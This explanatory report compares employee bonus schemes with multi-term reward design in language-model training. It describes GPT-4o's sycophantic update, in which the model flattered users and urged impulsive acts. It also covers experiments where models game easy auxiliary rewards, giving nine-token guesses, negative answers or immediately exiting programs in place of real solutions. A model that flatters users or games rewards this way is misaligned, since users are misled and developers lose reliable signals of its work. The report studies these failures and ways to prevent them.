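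In Lu's sample, the 1,035 nonprofit homes had fewer citations than the 4,244 for-profit ones, but they shifted effort towards the published scores to about the same extent. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were, if anything, more likely to get worse on unpublished care. These results give little support to the common claim that professional motivation protects unmeasured work, since nonprofit homes should show that protection if any do. *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren, 2012) found lower quality at for-profit homes in Minnesota, especially on things that residents and their families could not easily observe. Ownership may therefore affect how good unseen care is to begin with, but not how much of it a home gives up when the stakes rise on published scores. Ownership is a crude stand-in for motivation, though, since nurses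 in for-profit homes may care just as much about their patients.

Employers have also repaired the damage after it appeared. Bartel describes Safelite, a US company that replaces car windscreens. After it began paying installers for each windscreen, productivity rose by over 40% within a year, but quality fell. The company then required installers to repair their faulty work before taking on new jobs, so careless installers lost time they could have spent earning.

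An international law firm studied by Bartel and two colleagues had paid its partners solely on billable hours, so they had little reason to train junior lawyers or pass work to them. The firm reduced the commission on billable hours and added a bonus for other work, based partly on judgement. Partners then did significantly more non-billable work and billed fewer hours, and their teams' profits rose in the short term. The firm made both changes together, so their effects cannot be separated. When Quebec replaced doctors' fee for each service with a daily fee and a smaller fee per service, doctors provided fewer services and spent longer on each. Bartel counts this as better care, although longer appointments are not always better.

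Keeping the bonus small may also help, but the evidence is weak because the studies differ in many other ways. The bonus that damaged quality in the Chinese factories was worth about 40% of base pay, while a perfect score on the British distributor's scorecard was worth about 5%. Wells Fargo's payments were small too. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who averaged about 11 could earn $500. A quarter has about 63 working days, so the second $250 required about 126 more sales, or about $2 per sale. Many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their sales goals, and their jobs were worth far more to them than the bonus.

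## How trained models respond to several weighted reward terms

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the few public accounts of a reward term going wrong in a widely used product.

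OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

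A primary signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose a developer adds a second term that has the same weight and spread as the first and is uncorrelated with it. The spread of the total reward is then about 1.4 times that of the first term alone. If the training algorithm divides rewards by their spread, a given difference in the primary term has only about 71% of its earlier effect on training. OpenAI does not say whether it normalises rewards in this way, so this is only one possible reading of "weakened".

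OpenAI also doesn't say what the primary signal was, how much weight each signal had or how much more sycophantic the model became. It changed other things in the same update, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and how recent its training data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The case is good evidence that individually sensible changes can go wrong in combination, but it cannot show how much the thumbs-up term contributed.

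The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up data, the same kind of data that the new reward term used. A bank would have the same blind spot if it judged its sales bonus by sales.

### What group normalisation does to a sum

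Published experiments use smaller models than ChatGPT's, but they report the weights and change them one at a time. Most of them use the group method described earlier, in which the algorithm turns each response's reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA give an example of how this normalization affects a sum of rewards. A model writes two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1, for a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages, as do totals of 1 and 2. A response that earns both rewards therefore gets no stronger push than one that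 earns a single reward, whereas a manager who hits two equal targets earns twice the bonus of one who hits one.

Adding rewards together can also completely hide the differences between responses. Suppose a model writes three responses, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. All three totals are 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways to avoid this. One is to drop the division by $s$, so that totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1. The other is to normalise each reward separately and add the results, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 when one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither. Separate normalisation also removes differences in scale, like the one between the format and correctness terms in the tool-calling experiment, so terms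 with equal weights have roughly equal influence.

They tested both methods on that task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging five training runs. With the usual method, 76% of outputs had the required format and accuracy was 30.2%. Separate normalisation raised these figures to 81% and 32.8%. Without the division, the model learned one term and ignored the other, with accuracy of 29.3% and no outputs in the required format.

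### When one term is easier than the other

The same researchers trained three open models on competition mathematics with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of no more than 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the run they describe most fully, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 training steps, and correctness fell while the length reward rose. Correctness then recovered, but under the usual method it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

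The clearest losses were on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, where the starting models exceeded the length limit most often.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, rewards summed | Accuracy, rewards normalised separately | Over the limit before training | Over the limit, rewards summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% |
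| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% |

On the other four problem sets, accuracy under the summed reward rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, so the length term did not harm mathematical accuracy in general. The table also compares each model with its starting point, not with a model trained on correctness alone. Training cut off every response at 8,000 tokens, which may have discouraged long reasoning regardless of the length reward.

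Liu and colleagues had noticed that a model often concentrates on a much easier reward regardless of the weights. They then lowered the weight on length for the 7B model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Under the usual method, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. A large enough cut did change the model's behaviour, so "regardless of the weights" is too strong. But a developer who halved the weight would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that the weight didn't matter.

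A third reward term can also weaken an auxiliary term that was working. In a programming experiment, the researchers added a reward for code that runs without errors to the existing rewards for passing tests and brevity. Under the usual method, errors fell on all four test sets, from 14.1% to 3.9% on one, and the share of tests passed rose on three. But responses exceeded the length limit more often on three of the four. Code that crashes cannot pass its tests, so the new term supported the main goal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the cross-cost between passing tests and avoiding errors is probably negative.

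### Correct answers and short ones

In NVIDIA's experiments, the easy term made the models somewhat less accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) of the University of British Columbia and Amazon found cases in which an easy term replaced the main task entirely. They always used correctness as the primary term and added an auxiliary term that was easier to earn.

The mathematics models were trained on hard problems and tested on about 1,500 others. One auxiliary term rewarded responses under 200 tokens, which a developer might reasonably want. The other rewarded a negative final answer, as a faulty grader might. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so this term almost never rewards a correct answer. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

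| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity added | Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers added | Qwen3-4B, brevity added | Qwen3-4B, negative answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Equal weights, no division by spread | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
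| Each term normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |

Qwen3-4B scored 0.634 when trained on correctness alone. Adding a brevity term with equal weight reduced the score to 0.220 and the average response from 310 tokens to nine. The model had stopped working through problems and wrote only a guessed answer in the required format. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on correctness alone reasoned for 205 tokens and correctly answered 4, while the version trained on both terms wrote only "1". With the other auxiliary term and equal weights, both models gave negative answers to almost every question.

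Results were similar for programming. The primary term rewarded code that passed every test, and an auxiliary term rewarded code that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B solved 46% of problems before training, 59% after training on correctness alone, and 35% after training on both terms. When the researchers tightened the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, 91% of Qwen3-4B's programs exited almost immediately. It solved 11% of the problems, and the smaller model solved none.

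Li and colleagues got worse results when they used more reward terms. When they rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, both models first learned to be brief and then to answer with negative numbers, and ended with under 2% of their answers correct.

### Why equal weights favour the easy term

The collapse under equal weights follows from the implied exchange rate, at which one shortened answer makes up for one wrong answer. At the end of training on correctness and brevity, 20.7% of Qwen3-4B's responses were correct and all were short, so the average reward was about 0.60. The same model trained on correctness alone got 50.3% right and kept 19.9% short, which would average 0.35 under the summed reward. The guessing model was therefore much better by the developers' chosen measure.

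Li and colleagues prove a result for a simplified case with one prompt and three possible actions. One action earns nothing, an easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and a hard action attempts the primary reward but may fail. If the reward rule treats the two terms alike and gives more for one than for neither, training ends with the model always choosing the easy action, even if it strongly preferred the hard action at the start. The exceptions are when the hard action never fails or when every response that earns one reward also earns the other.

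The difference in reward between the two actions can be small. Suppose one response in ten earns both rewards whichever action the model takes. In the other nine, the easy action always earns its reward and the hard action earns its own 90% of the time. If the two rewards are simply added, the easy action averages 1.10 and the hard one 1.01, so the model's average reward is highest when it never chooses the hard action. In one of the researchers' calculations with these numbers, the model begins by choosing the hard action 45% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time. At first it chooses the hard action increasingly often, but the easy action gradually replaces it.

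The theorem covers only average updates in a case where the auxiliary term is easier by construction, and it doesn't establish how long the takeover lasts. In another calculation, the takeover needs about a million updates. The training runs, which lasted 500 steps, are better evidence that collapse can happen in practice.

### Why a small weight often failed

Unequal weights are the obvious remedy, and the theorem doesn't cover them, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 still failed in three of the four cases in the table. The reason must be different here, because this reward did not favour the behaviour that training produced. Qwen3-4B learned to write short answers that were correct 20% of the time and earned an average reward of 0.28. The correctness-only model's answers would have earned 0.47 under the same weights. The two failed runs on the smaller model also ended with policies that earned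 less than correctness-only training would have.

Group normalisation explains how training can move away from the higher reward. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a problem, and one of them is short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the short answer's advantage is 2.65. If the weight were 1, the average would be 0.125, the standard deviation 0.33 and the advantage again 2.65. In any group where correctness does not vary, the weight $w$ on the auxiliary term $a_i$ cancels:

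$$\frac{w a_i - w\bar a}{w s_a} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{s_a},$$

where $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are the average and standard deviation of the auxiliary term in the group. The developer's weight of 0.1 has no effect on exactly those problems that the model cannot yet solve.

Groups with no correct answer are common early in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered about 5% of the problems correctly on a single attempt. If every problem were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain no correct answer with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. The true share is higher because failures are concentrated on the harder problems.

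At first, most groups with no correct answer do no harm, because they contain no short answer either. Only about 1% of the starting model's responses were short. If lengths and correctness were spread evenly across problems, roughly 4% of groups would contain a short wrong answer and no correct one. But each of those groups makes short answers more likely, so more of the later groups contain one, and short answers spread before the model has learned much about answering correctly. Once half of the responses are short, nearly every group of wrong answers includes at least one, and the auxiliary term has its full effect on them.

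Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe auxiliary weight in their simplified case, assuming no response can earn both rewards. The table shows this weight as a fraction of the primary weight.

| How often the hard action succeeds | No division by spread | Group normalisation, model starts by favouring the hard action | Group normalisation, model starts by favouring the easy action |
|---|---|---|---|
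| 90% | 0.9 | Any below 1 | Any below 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

Without the division used in normalisation, the safe weight equals the success rate, as expected from comparing average rewards. With it, the safe weight is larger on easy tasks and much smaller on hard ones. Developers train on easy and hard problems together, so one weight has to suit them all. These figures suggest a small weight would be more reliable without the division, but Li and colleagues did not test this combination on real models because their training runs without the division used only equal weights.

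Qwen3-1.7B was trained with the reward for negative answers at several auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and 2% to 3% correct. The exception in the earlier table, Qwen3-4B with negative answers at a weight of 0.1, scored 0.616, close to correctness-only training. The larger model may have become good enough at mathematics before it learned to exploit the reward for negative answers, or it may only have delayed the collapse. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal weights matched the correctness-only version for most of its run, then fell from about 70% correct to 4%.

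### How far the results carry over

The 5% starting rate is partly a result of the experimental set-up. Li and colleagues cut off the smaller Qwen models' responses at 512 tokens, and the starting models' responses averaged 479 and 497 tokens, so many probably ended before reaching an answer. In their test of the 30-billion-parameter model, it got 5% of the problems right with a 512-token limit and 54% with a 4,096-token limit. Raising the limit makes groups without a correct answer much less common.

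Rewarding brevity did less damage in conditions like these. With the higher limit, and with brevity redefined as under 512 tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model alternated between bare guesses and full solutions and ended at 58% correct, compared with 71% when trained on correctness alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which started at 55% correct on easier problems, learned to reason briefly within its limit of 128 tokens. It still got more than half of its answers correct, compared with 77% without the brevity term. The NVIDIA runs, which had good starting models and a generous limit of 4,000 tokens, lost the least accuracy.

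With equal weights, the reward for negative answers was destructive on all five models, however well they performed before training. An answer can almost never earn both terms, so the model has to give up one to gain the other. Whether a summed reward causes a modest loss or a collapse therefore seems to depend on how often the model can earn both terms and how often it succeeds at the harder one at the start of training.

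Rewarding only responses that met both conditions did not prevent collapse either. Both Qwen models still ended up writing nine-token answers in the brevity experiment. A likely reason is that a long correct solution now received no reward, while a short guess occasionally received the full reward.

A collapse may also be hard to reverse. The researchers tried a rule adapted from a 2024 paper by Moskovitz and colleagues, which raises or lowers the auxiliary weight according to how often the model already earns that term. Once more than half of the responses were short, the rule cut the brevity weight to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The models still ended up writing nine-token answers, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.222. When a model no longer writes full solutions, the algorithm has none to reward, so removing the bad incentive is not enough to restore them.

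### A search agent with five reward terms

The auxiliary terms in Li and colleagues' experiments were artificial. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a reward built for ordinary use. Verma was training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Rewarding correctness alone did not teach it to search well, so he used a sum of five terms. The first, with a weight of 1, was correctness, measured by the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The second rewarded grounding, meaning that the words of the answer appeared in the passages the model had retrieved. The other three penalized the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed requests to the tool.

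After 500 steps, the model matched the reference answer exactly on an average of 26.8% of test questions. After 1,000 steps, that average had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure stood at about 88%. Shortly after step 1,300, the model collapsed and began producing very long outputs. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting responses off, so he doubled it, but the model collapsed again around step 1,400.

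Verma concludes that looking like a good searcher was easier for the model than being right. Each behavioural term gave reward whether or not the answer was correct, and he argues that new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. He reports neither the weights he used nor results for other weights, so his account does not test that claim. He also describes the model as earning points by searching a lot, but his own log records about one search per question at step 1,000. Some of his questions needed two or three searches, so the penalty on searching may have reduced accuracy directly.

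Verma's other runs complicate the lesson. When he removed all four auxiliary terms, the model searched excessively and training collapsed by about step 600. A later run with an ungated sum did not collapse, but it did worse than a version that rewarded good behaviour only when the answer was right. Verma thinks several unrelated terms keep training going because the model can still learn from one after it has exhausted another. This is plausible, but the runs don't isolate that effect. He also warns that his sets of results for the search agent are inconsistent with each other, and that some of the validation scores came from only about 36 questions per dataset.

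Li and colleagues' models improved steadily when rewarded for correctness alone, whereas Verma had the opposite experience. The tasks differ in that a model that searches can waste effort in ways that a model solving an equation cannot. Auxiliary terms may therefore be necessary for some tasks and dangerous for others.

### What recurs from the bonus plans

Managers also favour the measures that are easiest to improve, as bankers at Wells Fargo did with new accounts and the nursing homes in Lu's study seem to have done with some published scores. Trained models show the same pattern with Liu and colleagues' length reward and Verma's grounding term.

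Trained models can respond to weighted rewards more strongly than people do. The Chinese factory workers who let quality slip for a speed bonus still made alarms that mostly worked, and the nursing homes still provided the care that the scores left out, though less well. Qwen3-4B could have learned to answer half of its mathematics problems correctly, but it answered only 3% correctly when it was also rewarded for negative numbers. The closest case in contract theory is Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme example of an agent who can divide her attention freely and works only on the task that pays more. Real managers seldom go that far, partly because doing more of the same work becomes more tiring. The GPT-4o update looks closer to the managers' behaviour, since the model still answered questions while its manner changed, though OpenAI published no measurements to compare.

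Lowering a weight is also less dependable in training than in a bonus plan. If the bank from the first section reduced the weight on training hours from 20% to 10%, the most its branch manager could earn from them would fall by half, whatever the year's results. A reward weight has no such fixed effect under group normalisation. The bank would have the same problem if it shared a fixed bonus pool among eight branch managers in proportion to their scores. In a year when all eight missed their profit and satisfaction targets, training hours would decide how the entire pool was divided, despite their 10% weight.

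## Gates, constraints and weaker incentives as alternatives to reweighting

If reducing a measure's weight does not protect the main goal, a designer can change the rule that combines the measures or make rewards depend less on them. Firms do both, and most of their methods have a counterpart in AI training.

### Gates in bonus plans

A gate gives no credit for one measure unless another reaches a set level. Suppose the bank from the first section pays its branch manager nothing for profit unless customer satisfaction reaches 70. She scored 69, so she loses the £12,500 she had earned for profit, and her bonus falls from £17,300 to £4,800.

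One more survey point would now have been worth £12,700 to her instead of £200. But a manager who is sure of scoring 80 has no more reason to improve service than before. One who is stuck at 62 late in the year cannot open the gate, so extra profit earns her nothing and each survey point earns only the usual £200. Effort is therefore concentrated among managers near the threshold. Luck also matters more. If the survey's noise has a standard deviation of five points, a manager whose work deserves a 72 has about a one in three chance of losing her whole payment for profit.

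Wells Fargo's rule on funded accounts worked like a gate, and one regional head aimed for a share just above the minimum instead of as high as possible. Similarly, the oil and gas executives described earlier often landed exactly on or just above their targets.

"Zero-fatality" gateways are relatively common in executives' bonus plans in high-risk industries, according to Mallesons' *Responding to corporate crises managing accountability through remuneration*, a law firm's guide. But the amount at stake is usually small. Guerdon Associates' *Are executive pay outcomes sufficiently impacted by fatalities?* (2025), by an Australian pay consultancy, found nine companies among Australia's 100 largest that disclosed deaths and cut executives' bonuses over two financial years. The cuts ranged from 10% to 30%, and 10% was the most common. Three of the nine had a zero-fatality gateway, which in each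 case affected only the safety part of the bonus. An earlier count, Guerdon Associates' *It has been a bad year for fatalities*, covered 14 companies, of which ten cut bonuses and none cancelled the whole bonus.

The explosives maker Orica cut the safety component of its executives' bonuses, worth 10%, to zero after one death in 2024 (SafetyAtWorkBlog, *Should executives receive any bonuses if a workplace death has occurred?*, 2025). This is a strict threshold on one measure, because it does not affect the payment for profit. The pension fund Rest has a full gate, a "risk and behaviour gateway" that executives must pass before they can receive any variable pay (Rest, *Senior management evaluation*).

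A gate also has no further effect once it has closed. One company in Guerdon's 2025 sample had five deaths and cut bonuses by 10%, the same as companies with one death. Boards can use discretion in response. After four deaths in 2022, Glencore's board took 5% off its chief executive's bonus, which left him with 93.6% of the maximum, according to Australian Mining Review's *Management receives pay cut for multiple fatalities*. Guerdon recommends allowing discretion on top of a formula. Guerdon's evidence concerns pay cuts and shareholder votes, so it does not show whether gates made anyone safer.

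### Gates in training

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a gate that gives credit for an easy reward only when a harder one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = r_{\text{easy}} \times \mathbf{1}[\,r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\,].$$

The last factor is 1 if the harder reward reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. With this factor, a response under 4,000 tokens in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the AIME competition.

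| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards summed, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards summed, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Rewards normalised separately, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Rewards normalised separately, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy on AIME but also led to more long responses. On the other four problem sets, it changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. With summed rewards, accuracy fell slightly on three of them and stayed the same on the fourth. The gate also made the weight on length more useful, because cutting it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses, whereas most cuts to the ungated weight had done little.

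Li and colleagues put the gate into a single formula. If $R_1$ is the primary reward and $R_2$ the auxiliary one, the total is

$$R = R_1\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_2}{1 + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary term adds to a correct answer. The table compares this rule, with $\lambda = 1$, with three others for rewards of 0 or 1.

| Response | Gate, λ = 1 | Equal weights | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Lower of the two rewards |
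|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows why the gate prevents the collapse that a small weight allowed. When every answer in a group was wrong, normalisation favoured short ones, however small the weight on brevity. Under the gate every wrong answer scores zero, so such a group has no effect on training.

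Li and colleagues prove, in their simplified case, that training under the gate ends with the model always choosing the hard action, whatever it preferred at the start, as long as the hard action sometimes succeeds. The proof does not establish how quickly this happens. It took 1.2 million updates in one calculation where the two actions differed little because both earned both rewards 95% of the time.

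In practice the gate worked well on Qwen3-4B. Accuracy here is the share of test problems solved at least once in four attempts.

| Auxiliary term | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, gate | Effect of the gate on the rewarded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | 0.634 | 0.581 | Average length fell from 310 to 175 tokens |
| Negative answer | 0.634 | 0.632 | Negative answers stayed at about 4% |
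| Program under 60 milliseconds | 0.593 | 0.595 | Average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds |
| Program under 3 milliseconds | 0.593 | 0.585 | Share of such programs rose from 25.5% to 27.7% |

With the gate, answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and accuracy was about five percentage points lower. Summing the two rewards had cut accuracy to 22.0%. On a single attempt, which is what most users get, the gate reduced accuracy a little more, from 50.3% to 43.8%.

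A gate does not stop a model from writing short, wrong responses, even though it gives them no reward. On the smaller Qwen model, 39% of responses under the gate were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. The model probably learned to write less on problems it could solve and then wrote less on the others too, since it has to choose how much to write before the correctness of its answer is known.

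Changing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to that model. Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, and the share of short answers ranged from 43% to 62% without rising steadily. Normalisation is again part of the reason, because it cancels the size of the gap when a group has only two levels of reward. $\lambda$ therefore affects an update only if the group contains a wrong answer, a long correct one and a short correct one. Liu and colleagues found that their gated weight worked more predictably, so developers cannot yet assume either result.

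### Choosing what controls the gate

A gate helps only if the right term controls it. Li and colleagues choose the term by training a copy of the starting model on each one alone for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy drifts. The term that causes the least drift becomes the gate's condition. The starting model almost never takes shortcuts, such as always giving the same answer, so a term that rewards them should cause more drift. The auxiliary terms moved the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times as far per token as correctness did, so the test picked correctness every time. Developers usually know that correctness matters more than brevity, so the test would be more useful where the priority is less obvious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not prove that a term is a good goal.

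Some designs gate only part of the reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images and text, multiplies its reward for good reasoning steps by the correctness of the final answer. It also gives credit for the right format, with a weight of 0.10, even when the answer is wrong. If the algorithm normalises rewards within groups, format could determine every update on problems the model cannot solve.

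Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, make the easy term, formatting, a condition for reward. Their model answers medical multiple-choice questions and earns a point for a correct answer only if it is in the required format. They also subtract a penalty if the reasoning closely resembles a stock phrase such as "the correct answer is", which suggests that the model gave its answer without working it out. They report less reward hacking and good accuracy. However, the penalty applies only above a set level of similarity, so a policy could in principle learn to stay just below it, much as managers adjust their results around a bonus threshold.

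Verma used a smooth gate for his search agent. His correctness score measures overlapping words and can take any value between 0 and 1, so a strict gate would have needed an arbitrary cut-off. With the smooth gate, credit for good searching grows gradually with the correctness score.

### When every answer passes

Gates have the opposite weakness on problems the model finds easy. If every response in a group is correct, they all pass, and only the auxiliary term separates them. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect when the algorithm normalises each term separately. If all eight answers in a group are correct and one scores 0.01 lower for length, that answer's combined score is −2.47. In a group with four correct answers, all with full marks for length, and four wrong ones, each wrong answer scores −1.87. Training therefore discourages the slightly long correct answer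 more strongly than the wrong ones.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the same problem in a different design. A response earns 1 if it agrees with the most common answer in its group and −1 if it does not. The auxiliary adjustment is at most 0.05, too small to rank a disagreeing response above an agreeing one. But if the whole group agrees, normalisation almost cancels the small weight, and the adjustment drives the update.

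Leng and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing in the same run. Each task had its own primary reward and a gated reward for length, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Late in one model's training, 16% of the groups of mathematics answers used for updates contained only correct answers.

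Their remedy adjusts the auxiliary scores within each group as little as possible to meet two conditions. A response with a higher primary score must not get less auxiliary credit than one with a lower primary score, and responses with full primary marks must all get the same auxiliary credit. Compared with the ordinary gate, this raised the average score over 15 tests by more than four points on all three models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics rose from 41.3 to 48.8 and writing from 62.3 to 68.6.

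However, every correct answer in mathematics gets full marks, so the second condition removes any reward for making a correct answer shorter. The average length score of correct mathematics answers fell during training. Li and colleagues wanted to reward short correct answers because that reward shortened their answers by 44%. A developer who mainly wants accuracy may prefer Leng and colleagues' method, while one who needs short answers may prefer the simpler gate.

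### Limits of the gate evidence

Most of the evidence that gates prevent collapse comes from Li and colleagues' experiments with artificial auxiliary rewards, each scored 0 or 1. Their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, reached 66.3% accuracy when a gate combined the brevity reward with correctness, 57.9% when the two were summed and 70.8% when it was trained on correctness alone.

The gate reduced accuracy more on other models. On two Llama models trained on easier problems, it cut single-attempt accuracy from 76.6% to 65.7% on one and 62.7% on the other. A Llama model that initially solved only 6% of the harder problems reached 20.1% with correctness alone, 17.9% with the gate and 17.2% with the sum. Li and colleagues estimate the noise in such figures at about two percentage points, so the gate had no clear advantage over the sum on that model.

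Every experiment also had one clear main goal, and in mathematics and programming, software could check whether it was met. For writing, Leng and colleagues used a judge model's score as the main goal. Their gains were smaller when a different judge scored the results, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the first judge. A chatbot that has to be both helpful and harmless has two main goals, and Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

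### Constraints

Developers can also set a limit on one term and raise another as far as possible within it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the formula for a well-known version, Safe RLHF. One model grades helpfulness, $r$, and another grades harm, $c$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau,$$

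where $\tau$ is the most harm allowed on average. The middle term is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the starting model.

Most algorithms turn the limit into a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that they adjust during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a procedure that trains the policy for a while with the weight fixed, then raises the weight if the policy breaks the limit and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero. A firm would do something similar if it raised the weight on safety every quarter until accidents fell to an acceptable rate, and then lowered it.

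The limit applies to average harm, so a model can meet it and still give a few very harmful responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that the theory guarantees the limit only on average over the policies that training passes through, and that nobody can sensibly average the parameters of large models. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. The weight can also adjust too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that in a method by Moskovitz and colleagues, the weights stayed high for too long after the policy had met its limits.

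That method sensibly aims to find the point beyond which a higher reward no longer means better answers, as judged by a more trusted grader, and to reward the term only up to that point. The maximum in a bonus plan works in much the same way.

Li and colleagues' adapted version, described earlier, cut the weight on brevity to zero too late to prevent a collapse. The rule asked for at least half of the responses to earn the auxiliary term. The weight $\nu$ on that term started at 0.5 and changed after each batch:

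$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \text{share earning the term})\}.$$

Two features of this version may have contributed to the collapse. The original method allows weights between −1 and 1, whereas this version did not allow negative weights, so it could stop rewarding short answers but never penalise them. Its limit was also on brevity, so nothing increased the weight on correctness as accuracy fell. Because Li and colleagues did not test a limit on correctness, their result is weak evidence against constraints in general. On the two Llama models, the same rule kept accuracy above 60% with the brevity term, close to the gate's results.

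### Paying for the weaker result

Another rule pays for the lower of two scores. The loan officer from the earlier example, with 120% of her target for new loans and 40% for repayment, would score 40%. Ten more points on repayment would raise her score by ten, while more new loans would add nothing, so the rule rewards effort only on her weaker task.

When the reward is the lower of two scores that are each 0 or 1, a response must earn 1 on both to get any reward, so a long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one. As described earlier, this rule failed with the brevity term. With the term for negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B solved 39% of problems and Qwen3-4B solved 5%, compared with 48% and 63% after training on correctness alone. Few of the problems have negative answers, so the models could seldom earn a reward. The gate avoids this because it gives a correct positive answer half a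 point.

### Weaker incentives and separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies do not require a better formula. An employer can pay a flat wage, as in their builder example, or give the easily measured work to one person and the rest to another.

Dropping the auxiliary term from the reward is the nearest equivalent of a flat wage. Leng and colleagues also tried setting every gated term's weight to zero, which raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on all three models and lowered writing scores by more than four. Halving the weights raised mathematics scores far less. Contract theory would suggest this pattern if brevity competes with solving problems, while the auxiliary rewards for writing capture part of what makes writing good. Li and colleagues' 2024 method, ODIN, scores length separately from quality and trains only on the quality score, which gives length no weight.

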